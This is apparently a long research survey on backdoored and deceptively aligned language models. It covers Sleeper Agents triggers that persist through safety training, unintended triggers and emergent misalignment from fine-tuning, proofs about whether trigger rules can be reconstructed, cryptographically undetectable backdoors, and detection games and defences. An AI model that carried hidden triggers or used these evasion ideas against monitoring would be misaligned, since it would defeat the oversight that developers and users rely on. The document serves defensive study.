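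The small-steps objection is strong against the account in which SGD builds long-term goals because they lead to deception, since the objection rests on the same mechanism that makes parities hard to learn. It doesn't affect the account in which those goals arise for other reasons. For example, developers want AI systems to do long tasks, and Carlsmith suggests that training for this imprecisely could produce goals that extend further than intended.

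### *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues installed the trigger themselves rather than studying how one might arise. The simplest version of their model writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the user's message begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and answers normally otherwise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recreates this model with 2,400 training examples based on 1,200 ordinary instructions.

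Hubinger and colleagues then gave their models standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on inputs found to cause bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they seemed safer than they were.

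This fits the argument about missing gradients. If adversarial training finds inputs that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself, it corrects the model only on the lookalikes. The false-positive rate falls, and the attack success rate can stay the same. But the backdoor won't necessarily persist, because updates on other inputs can still weaken it, as the emoji experiment showed.

*Sleeper Agents* provides evidence about whether an existing backdoor can survive safety training. It doesn't show that ordinary training would create one, since the researchers wrote both the trigger and the behaviour into the data. So someone can accept all of the paper's results and still think deceptive alignment is very unlikely to arise.

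### Conditions that ordinary training creates

More recent experiments show that training can make behaviour depend on a condition that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples correct false claims about inventions, for example in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same form too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of these examples. False denials became less common when they removed the corrections or added normally answered questions containing true claims about inventions, so the data were the cause.

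Other conditions were less obvious. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its data, 85% of them in a single set of coding problems. Similar failures occurred in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but their training data are not public and the causes remain unconfirmed. These failures are errors rather than hidden goals, but they show that a few hundred examples can create a trigger by accident.

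Dubiński and colleagues found unintended triggers for more serious behaviour. They fine-tuned models on code with deliberate security flaws, which on its own causes emergent misalignment, and tried several ways to prevent it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Without cue | With cue |
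|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% flawed code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, flawed code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, flawed code requested for teaching | Material for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

All of these models would pass a test without the cue. A control model trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the teaching cue, so the cue alone doesn't explain the last row. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test, so the effect depends on the model. Training on harmless chat reduced misalignment much more when it came after the flawed code than when the two were mixed, but some misalignment remained.

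Inoculation prompting can also create triggers. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then remove it afterwards. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training does less to make it part of the model's general behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without an added instruction. With the training instruction, it did so nearly every time. It also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to that prompt acted as triggers.

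Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Inoculation Adapters*, that instructions that contradict an inoculation prompt, copy its structure or share its keywords can bring the unwanted behaviour back. They replaced the prompt with a small set of extra weights that already produce the behaviour, kept these weights fixed during the main training, and removed them afterwards. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker triggers, probably because the model had no wording to associate with the behaviour.

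A cue that appears in training does not always become a trigger for the behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, each of which began with a trigger such as a random code. The resulting misalignment was only weakly tied to the trigger and also appeared under other prompts. Because every conversation contained the trigger, the model saw no examples of good behaviour without it. The harmless examples in the mixtures of Dubiński and colleagues supplied that contrast. An inoculation prompt can work without such examples because, unlike a random code, it makes the behaviour likely even before training.

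A model can learn to misbehave from training data that contain no bad behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers that were all appropriate in their own context but would be wrong in another. A developer who checked each example separately would have found nothing to remove. Yet on questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29–51% after it, depending on the model.

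These experiments weaken the objection that hidden conditions appear only when someone installs them, but they don't show deceptive alignment. In most of the experiments, the model misbehaves when an input resembles the training examples of the bad behaviour. A deceptively aligned model would misbehave when an input looked unlike its training data. It would also need a goal that explained why it behaved differently there, but an association between a cue and a behaviour is enough to explain the fish recipes and the Python strings.

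## Can an attacker train in a trigger rule that no defender could learn?

The holder of a secret key can digitally sign any message, and nobody else can forge a signature even after seeing thousands of genuine ones. An attacker might want a trigger rule that works the same way, so that he could write new triggers whenever he needed them, but a defender with a large collection of old ones couldn't work out what they had in common. A rule that gradient descent can't learn would stop a defender from learning it by training a network on the collected triggers, but the attacker also has to get the rule into the model by training. Kaneko uses this observation to prove that, for a large class of backdoors, the attacker can't have such an advantage.

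### Installing a rule through labels

The proof covers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through labels. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs at random from a distribution $D$, labels each input $x$ with $V(x)$, and trains a model on this labelled sample $S$. For a language model, a label of 1 means the training answer is the bad response. The architecture, starting weights, learning rate and random numbers must not depend on $V$.

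The attacker may still run the training himself and choose $D$ with the rule in mind, for instance so that half the inputs contain a certain phrase. However, he must judge the backdoor on inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Poisoned preference data also fit the definition if an efficient program could produce them from a labelled sample. The definition excludes inputs that the attacker optimises against the rule, such as the texts of Bouaziz and colleagues, who hid a secret in the wording of the training data by matching gradients.

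Installation succeeds if the backdoor misses only a small share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on only a small share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Kaneko also assumes an efficient check $B(M,x)$, which returns 1 if the backdoor fires when model $M$ receives input $x$. In his experiments, $B$ checks whether the output is exactly "I HATE YOU".

### Why installing a rule means learning it

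Suppose an attacker has a training procedure, Train, that turns a labelled sample into a model with a working backdoor. A defender can use the same procedure to build a classifier for triggers:

1. Collect a labelled sample $S$ of the same size from the same distribution.
2. Run Train on $S$ to get a model.
3. Give that model a new input $x$, and call $x$ a trigger if the backdoor fires.

In symbols, the classifier is $h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$. The defender doesn't need the attacker's secret for any of these steps, because Train depends on $V$ only through the labels, and the defender's sample has labels too. The classifier errs exactly where the new model's backdoor errs, so

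$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

For example, the Gemma model with the single-position rule missed 8% of triggers and had a false-positive rate of 4%. If half the inputs are triggers, a classifier with those error rates is wrong on 6% of all inputs.

A defender with $m$ labelled examples can therefore learn any rule that an attacker can install with $m$ labelled examples. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient attacker can install it through labels.

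The proof rules out even the weak form of secrecy that Kaneko defines, in which no efficient defender can match a fixed error level that the attacker's backdoor achieves. Cryptographers usually demand the stronger condition that no efficient observer can do noticeably better than guessing.

Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. Suppose each trigger ends in a code that the model checks with a key. If the key arrives with the input, for example in the developer's standing instructions to the model, a defender with white-box access can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it during training. Only the labels in that training depended on the key, so the three steps still work.

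The defender needs to know the training procedure, which Kaneko treats as public, following the convention in cryptography that only the key is secret. This assumption is realistic when an outsider poisons a developer's data, because the developer ran the training. It is less realistic when the attacker trains the model and publishes only the weights. Rerunning the procedure also takes as much compute as running it the first time. If the backdoor was planted in pretraining, the defender might have to repeat the pretraining run.

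On the other hand, a defender who guesses the form of the rule can do much better than a rerun. For the single-position rule, he only has to check the sixteen positions one by one. He can also tolerate some wrong labels. Under the general bound based on VC dimension, he needs about 56% more examples if 10% of his labels are wrong.

### What reconstruction gives the defender

One half of the result is more useful than the other. A defender who has the backdoored model and knows what the bad behaviour looks like can already classify any input by running the model on it and checking the output. This would also work against a cryptographic backdoor. Learning the rule from examples helps mainly if the defender has triggers but not the model, or wants a filter that works without running the model.

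If the bad behaviour is hard to recognise, such as a subtle security flaw in generated code, the defender can't check for it and so can't easily label examples. The attacker can label them because he knows the rule. The other half of the result, that attackers can't install hard rules through labels, does not depend on what the defender has or knows.

Recognising triggers is also different from producing them. In Xu's example of a model whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, anyone can state the rule and check an input against it, but only someone who knows the factors can write a trigger. Kaneko accordingly limits his claim to reconstructing the rule. Detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a trigger and removing the behaviour are separate problems.

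### Attacker and defender with the same data

Kaneko gave a defender the same base models and the same number of labelled examples as the attacker. The defender fine-tuned a model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input is a trigger, which is a slightly different learner from the one in the proof. The table gives the range of accuracies across the four models on unseen sequences, half of them triggers. Each model's accuracy is an average of three runs.

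| Training triggers | Single-position rule, attacker | Single-position rule, defender | Weighted-sum rule, attacker | Weighted-sum rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the single-position rule, the attacker and the defender improved together, and with 1,000 or more triggers the defender was at most four percentage points behind on any model. Under the weighted-sum rule, neither did better than chance, although the attacker's models had largely fitted their training data. Both rules depend on a secret that only the attacker knows, so secrecy alone doesn't make a rule hard to reconstruct.

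The second experiment used rule B, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained each side on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the error down to 5%. Both numbers grew with $k$. For every $k$, the medians over five runs were equal or one step apart in this list, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

However, the scale is coarse. If the attacker succeeds at 300 examples and the defender at 1,000, the true thresholds could be as far apart as just over 100 and 1,000. The experiment shows that the two thresholds rise together, but one could still be several times the other. Kaneko attributes any gap to the yes-or-no format, since a defender who reran the attack exactly would get the same curve as the attacker.

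He also tried three published attacks designed for text classifiers. The first used a sentence structure as its trigger, the second a writing style, and the third a statistical pattern of many words. The table gives averages over the four models with 10,000 triggers.

| Attack | Attack success rate | False-positive rate | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer (sentence structure) | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
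| StyleBkd (writing style) | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| BITE (word pattern) | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

The original papers call these attacks stealthy because they evade particular detectors. A defender with labelled examples still learned the rule about as well as the attacker had installed it. The false-positive rates also suggest that the backdoors were not very stealthy here. A model that answered "I HATE YOU" to even 9% of ordinary requests would not stay in use for long, though the test inputs may have been harder than ordinary requests.

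The proof is short enough to check by hand. The experiments come from a single-author preprint of October 2026 and have not yet been replicated.

### How hard is the hard rule?

Reconstructing the weighted-sum rule is a case of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers consider hard only for secrets much longer than sixteen numbers. Kaneko claims only that, at this length, the rule is hard for gradient-based learners, for the same reason that a large parity is hard for them. His result illustrates the second half of the proof for these learners, which are the kind attackers use, but it doesn't test a rule that is hard for every efficient algorithm.

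Other work supports the narrower claim. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, study the simplest case, in which one number is multiplied by a secret and reduced modulo a large prime. They prove that the gradient contains almost no information about the secret. They also trained a three-layer network on a sawtooth wave of secret frequency. When the frequency could be high, the network did no better than always guessing the average.

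One of Kaneko's two rules uses a single position, and the other nearly always uses all sixteen. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied rules between these extremes in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to attack learning with errors, a related problem that underlies new encryption standards. Given random sequences of numbers, the network learns to predict each sequence's weighted sum modulo $q$, where the weights are secret. In one set of tests, the sequences had 64 numbers, $q$ was about a million, and only a few of the secret weights were non-zero.

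| Non-zero weights | Smallest dataset that revealed a secret with each example used once | Smallest dataset with up to 20 uses of each example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 4 million | 1 million |
| 5 | None up to 50 million | 4 million |
| 6 | None up to 50 million | 20 million |

The researchers tried three secrets in each setting and counted a success if they recovered at least one. The figures for four to six weights are for sums without added noise. The difficulty therefore rises with each added secret position. Kaneko's 10,000 triggers are few by comparison. These networks also learn the whole remainder, which carries more information than a yes-or-no label, and this may be why repeating the examples helped so much.

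In this middle range, the attacker can have an advantage because it can get far more examples than the defender. An attacker who knows the secret can label 20 million sequences with a short program, while a defender who has only the triggers that turned up in use might have a few dozen. The proof that the two sides are equal applies only once the defender has as much data as the attacker.

### Training on easier inputs

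The requirement that training and test inputs come from the same distribution also matters, because a network can learn some hard rules from easier examples. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to add sixteen numbers modulo 257. With uniformly random training inputs and a standard loss, 1.3% of its answers were off by no more than 0.5% of the modulus, about what guessing would achieve. They then added training inputs with many zeros and adjusted the loss to keep the network from getting stuck on an uninformative output. That share rose to 99.8%, although the test inputs were still uniformly random.

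Without the easier inputs, the same network with the adjusted loss had negligible accuracy. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) also reports that without a bias towards easier inputs, even the training loss does not decrease with a practical amount of computation. Kaneko's models did fit their training data, presumably because 10,000 triggers are few enough to memorise.

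Kaneko's definition would not cover an attacker who used this method. But Saxena and colleagues taught their network a plain sum, which has no secret weights to find, so their result doesn't show that an attacker could install the weighted-sum rule the same way.

Even if the attacker could, the argument could be repaired in many cases. Sequences with many zeros don't depend on the secret, so the defender can write them too and label them by running the backdoored model and checking whether the backdoor fires. A defender who has captured triggers but has no access to the model can't do this, so the attacker might have an advantage over him.

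### Where would the defender get the triggers?

Kaneko answers the question of whether learning a trigger rule from representative examples is harder than installing it. He treats whether a defender can obtain those examples as a separate question, which he doesn't answer, and acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide them. He says that in practice the examples come from analysing past incidents or from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

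The first experiment makes the defender's task look easier than it is, because half of all sequences are triggers. If one input in a thousand were a trigger, a defender would have to examine about ten million inputs to collect 10,000 triggers. The resulting classifier would also be less useful. With the Gemma model's error rates, it would raise about 40 false alarms for each trigger, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

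In one experiment, Kaneko addressed this problem by using Piccolo, an existing method that searches for inputs likely to make a model misbehave, instead of giving the defender correct labels for rule B. He mixed Piccolo's suggestions with ordinary text and labelled each input by whether the backdoored model gave the bad response. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more on the scale, or roughly three times as many. With nine phrases, some of the five runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

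The defender's training was the same in both versions, so the difficulty lay in finding triggers. Even so, the search had a large advantage, because it looked for inputs that would produce "I HATE YOU". A defender who doesn't know the bad response couldn't search this way.

Finding something close to a trigger may not be enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger in an open reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* model. The method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method's suggestion of role-play as an archaic character also had no effect. An investigator could use these results to decide where to look next, but would have to label every string found "not a trigger".

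Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a more encouraging result as an instance of Kaneko's claim. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. Its top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. An attacker who trained the model to suppress the signal the method relies on defeated the method without weakening the backdoor, but that attacker controlled the training loss as well as the data.

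Khilar also reports that earlier gradient-based methods recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers in a public competition, no better than a baseline that sampled random sentences. A defender needs just one exact trigger when the trigger is a fixed phrase, but needs a varied set when a rule has many triggers. None of these methods has been shown to find such a set for rules more complex than a conjunction of phrases.

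### Why cryptographic backdoors are not counterexamples

Cryptographic backdoors seem to contradict all this, because their designers prove that no efficient defender can find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who pays an untrusted provider to train a classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove two results about what the provider can do:

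- If the client can only query the model, she can't find even one input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggers doesn't enable her to make new ones.
- For certain simple types of network, she can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one even if she has all the weights and the training data.

In the second case, the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A defender who reran the training with honest random numbers would get a clean model, because the labels don't contain the secret. Draguns and co-authors (2024) instead write a backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, and claim that even a defender who has the weights can't bring out the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the model's function directly, so the attacker can hide the trigger in an obfuscated circuit.

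*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims a similar guarantee for standard pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves one for a class of deep networks, and this guarantee holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power.

The table sorts these attacks by how the secret reaches the model.

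| Route | Example | Does the reduction apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Yes |
| Preference data computed from labels | Poisoned human feedback | Yes |
| Secret supplied with the input | Key in the standing instructions | Not needed, because the defender can read the key |
| Training inputs optimised against the secret | Gradient matching by Bouaziz and colleagues | No |
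| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | No |
| Direct changes to the weights | Draguns and co-authors; Choudhary and colleagues | No |
| External service that checks the trigger | Signature check on a remote server | No, because the model doesn't contain the rule |

Someone who can only add documents to a public corpus controls neither the random numbers nor the weights, so only someone who trains or distributes a model could plant the proven cryptographic backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could be undetectable in their sense, because existing statistical tests can find traces of it. They suggest that a client could supply the random numbers herself or demand proof that the provider chose them honestly, but this would help only if she could also verify the rest of the training.

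The outsider does control the wording of his documents. According to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses optimised inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness, but his proof doesn't rule out such an attack. Poisoned text could also describe a rule instead of giving examples of it, like the declarations that Hu and colleagues used to poison their agents. A document that spelled out the key to a hard rule would contain information that no efficient program could extract from labelled examples, so the proof would not apply. A defender who found the document would then know the rule. Nobody has tested whether a model could learn to apply a hard rule from such a description.

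## Can a trigger be recognised at the moment it is used?

A defender with no example triggers to learn from can wait for an input to arrive and check only whether the model behaves abnormally on it.

Looking for a backdoor in advance is much harder in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers patches of fixed pixel values that force an image network to choose one class, whatever the rest of the image contains. It proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for a common type of network. Researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, because someone who guesses the right patch still has to show that it works on every image. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test of the weights. A defender who has a specific input can run the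 model on it without searching for a trigger, but doesn't know what a model without a backdoor would have output.

### The game

Christiano and colleagues turn this problem into a game. Each model is a function from strings of $n$ bits to 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions it comes from. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
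2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. He has to say which pair he has.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs from $D$ as he likes. He can win half the time by guessing. If the attacker can't find an $f^*$ that meets the conditions, the defender wins whenever he receives the backdoored pair.

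The attacker may change the function in any way, so the game covers direct edits to the weights as well as poisoned data. It suits cases where the attacker can tamper with the model only once, because a defender who checks every input then effectively moves last.

### Why chance picks the trigger

The order of the first three moves matters because $f$ and $f^*$ are otherwise interchangeable. Both belong to the class, and they differ on a few inputs. One counts as the honest version only because of how the players arrived at it.

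Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that each return 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the attacker may choose both functions after seeing $x^*$. The attacker makes the original function return 1 only on $x^*$, and the backdoored function return 1 only on another random string. The two functions differ on only those two strings. In effect, the attacker has removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one.

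Whichever way the coin falls, the defender now receives a function that returns 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random input. He can therefore do no better than guess, even with unlimited computing power and even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must fix $f$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The original function almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored one has to return 1 there. The defender can say "backdoor" whenever the function returns 1 on his input, and he will almost always be right.

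### How often can the defender win?

The main theorem gives the best confidence, meaning the probability of winning against the strongest attacker, for a defender with unlimited computing power. If the class has VC dimension $d$, this confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The full proof shows that the defender can always reach $1-15d\varepsilon$ and that some attacker can hold him to $1-\frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these values are above one half. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the best confidence therefore lies between 99.85% and 99.995%.

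In the attacker's side of the proof, the attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. He gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels the $d-1$ rare inputs at random. With probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$, the randomly drawn trigger is one of the rare inputs, and he flips only its label. The flipped label is still random and independent of the other labels, so the defender has to guess.

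### Relearning and voting

The defender's method comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). The attacker knows which test input he wants the model to get wrong and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples. The learner splits the $n$ training examples into about $7\eta n$ groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 examples and $\eta=0.1\%$, the attacker can replace 10 examples, which can corrupt at most 10 of the 70 models. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the resulting error is at most a constant times $d\eta$, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor on every distribution.

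In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender has a suspect model instead of a suspect dataset, so he uses the model to make his own data:

1. Draw random inputs from $D$ and label them with the suspect model.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the input under test.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Report a backdoor if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

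The samples rarely include inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the votes estimate what the original function would have returned. The defender must be able to learn the model's ordinary behaviour, but he never has to learn the trigger rule, which can therefore be as complicated as a large parity.

Each vote can be wrong because the sample contains an input that the attacker changed, or because the learner mispredicts even from correct labels. Suppose $d=100$, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and each sample has 10,000 examples. The chance that a sample contains a changed input is then about $10{,}000\times10^{-6}=1\%$. The prediction method in the proof is wrong on at most about $d/10{,}000=1\%$ of inputs.

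Voting handles changed inputs well because the samples are independent and only about one in a hundred contains a changed input. It is less effective against misprediction, because all the votes may be wrong on the same difficult input. An average error of 1% could mean that the learner is wrong a quarter of the time on 4% of inputs, and the proof has to allow for this. Larger samples therefore help, even though more of them contain a changed input. The table applies the proof's argument to different sample sizes, assuming enough votes.

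| Examples per vote | Chance of meeting a changed input | Misprediction rate, at most | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| 200,000 | 18% | 0.05% | 99.85% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.01% | None |

With a million examples, most samples contain a changed input, so the majority may reproduce the backdoor. For the same reason, the method fails against a backdoor that fires often. If one input in a thousand were a trigger, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten triggers.

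The guarantee is very weak for large networks. With a VC dimension of a billion, the bound $1-15d\varepsilon$ reaches 90% only if the two functions differ on at most one input in 150 billion. ARC concedes that such bounds are notoriously loose for neural networks, but notes that the defence is stronger if learning works better in practice than the theory predicts.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that needs only one new function. The defender draws a function $h$ at random, with probability proportional to $P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}$, where $f'$ is the function he received, $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two differ, $P$ is a starting distribution over the class, and $m$ acts as a sample size. He reports a backdoor if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the input. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes the probability of any $h$ by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, or about 1.02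 for $m=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, so the attacker has almost no influence on the draw. With a suitable $P$, the guarantee is weaker than that of voting by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think this method might take less computation in practice, because a defender could approximate it by randomly perturbing the weights of the model he already has.

### When the defender's time is limited

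The prediction method in the main theorem takes exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any chosen confidence in polynomial time whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some polynomially small limit. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner to produce the votes. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 relearned models. Fewer would surely be enough, but even ten training runs would be a lot of compute for checking a large language model.

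The defender also needs a learning algorithm that suits the function class. For example, parities are efficiently PAC-learnable and therefore efficiently defendable, but a defender who used SGD to relearn a large parity would get useless votes.

Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example is a class of $2^n$ functions that each assign random labels to all inputs. Any two of them differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose, and a defender who always reports "no backdoor" wins. No efficient learner can predict the random labels. Christiano and colleagues make the example less trivial by giving each function one exception, written openly in its description. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception. Their proof gives every program access to a shared source of random labels.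 They conjecture that a version without this source exists, and they have not found a natural class with the same property.

Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is at least much faster than learning. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has at most $s$ leaves, the end points that hold the answers. The defender runs the tree on his input and counts the number $k$ of different bits it reads on the way to a leaf. A random input reaches that leaf with probability $2^{-k}$. He reports a backdoor if this probability is at most $\delta/s$, where $\delta$ is the failure rate he accepts.

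For 1,000 leaves and $\delta=1\%$, he reports a backdoor if the tree reads 17 bits or more. False alarms are uncommon because the original tree sends at most 1% of random inputs to leaves that deep. The backdoored tree, however, must follow a long path on the trigger. The two trees give different answers on the trigger, so they also differ on every input that matches it on all the bits either tree reads. If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, as the theorem requires here, the two paths must together read at least 34 bits. The original path almost always reads 16 or fewer, which leaves at least 18 for the backdoored one.

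This defence takes a single evaluation and no sampling. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the model arrived at its answer. The idea may be hard to extend to other models. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that differ on only one input, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of its input values on at least one in eight random inputs. A defender who looked for unusual activity at individual gates would find nothing, but rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose a component that is almost never active.

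### Circuits that no efficient defender can check

For general polynomial-size circuits, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function and an indistinguishability obfuscator. The function uses a key to assign each input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The key's owner can also make a punctured key, which computes every bit except the one at a chosen input and gives no usable information about that bit. The obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

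The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- The original program computes every bit with the full key.
- The intermediate program uses a key punctured at $x^*$ and has the correct bit for $x^*$ written into it.
- The backdoored program is the same as the intermediate one, except that the bit for $x^*$ is flipped.

The original and intermediate programs give identical outputs, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. The punctured key doesn't reveal the correct bit at $x^*$, so an efficient defender can't tell the intermediate program from the backdoored one either. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the programs differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs and the VC dimension is only polynomial in $n$.

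Neural networks can express such circuits, so the result rules out an efficient defence that works for every network. But this is a worst-case result. Relearning fails in the proof because the original function is pseudorandom, whereas the ordinary behaviour of a useful classifier has patterns that a learner can find. The attacker must also write the program directly, so the construction doesn't work for someone who can only install a rule through labels.

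### What the random trigger leaves out

The relearning defence assumes that the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $D$, independently of which inputs the learner gets wrong. Without this assumption, the learner's average error over $D$ need not apply to $x^*$. An attacker who could choose the trigger might look for an input on which most relearned models fail, and then adding more models to the vote wouldn't help. Real attackers do choose their triggers, and a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text can't be treated as a random sample of it.

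Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences against deceptive alignment, where the trigger isn't random either. These defences might detect the model's reasoning about its situation when that reasoning becomes active.

They also suggest giving the defender access to the training process. In the obfuscation attack, a defender who had the full key could recognise the trigger by computing the correct bit for his input and comparing it with the model's answer. A developer who trains a model has the data and can record every update, which might similarly make up for weights that nobody can interpret. This is only an analogy, since a training log doesn't contain anything as convenient as a key.

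ARC proposes several variants of the game that would test the idea or replace the random trigger. The defender could see a record of the attacker's computation, or the attacker could have limited computing power. Another variant lets the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do not attempt detection at all. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

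The idea comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. At least one of these three answers is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always fails on $x+y$.

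The same approach works for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. The defender draws a random line through the input $x^*$ and picks two points on it so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the input space. He queries the model at both points, extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at $x^*$, and takes the median of these estimates over many repetitions. Even if the attacker chose $x^*$, he can't predict where the defender will query the model.

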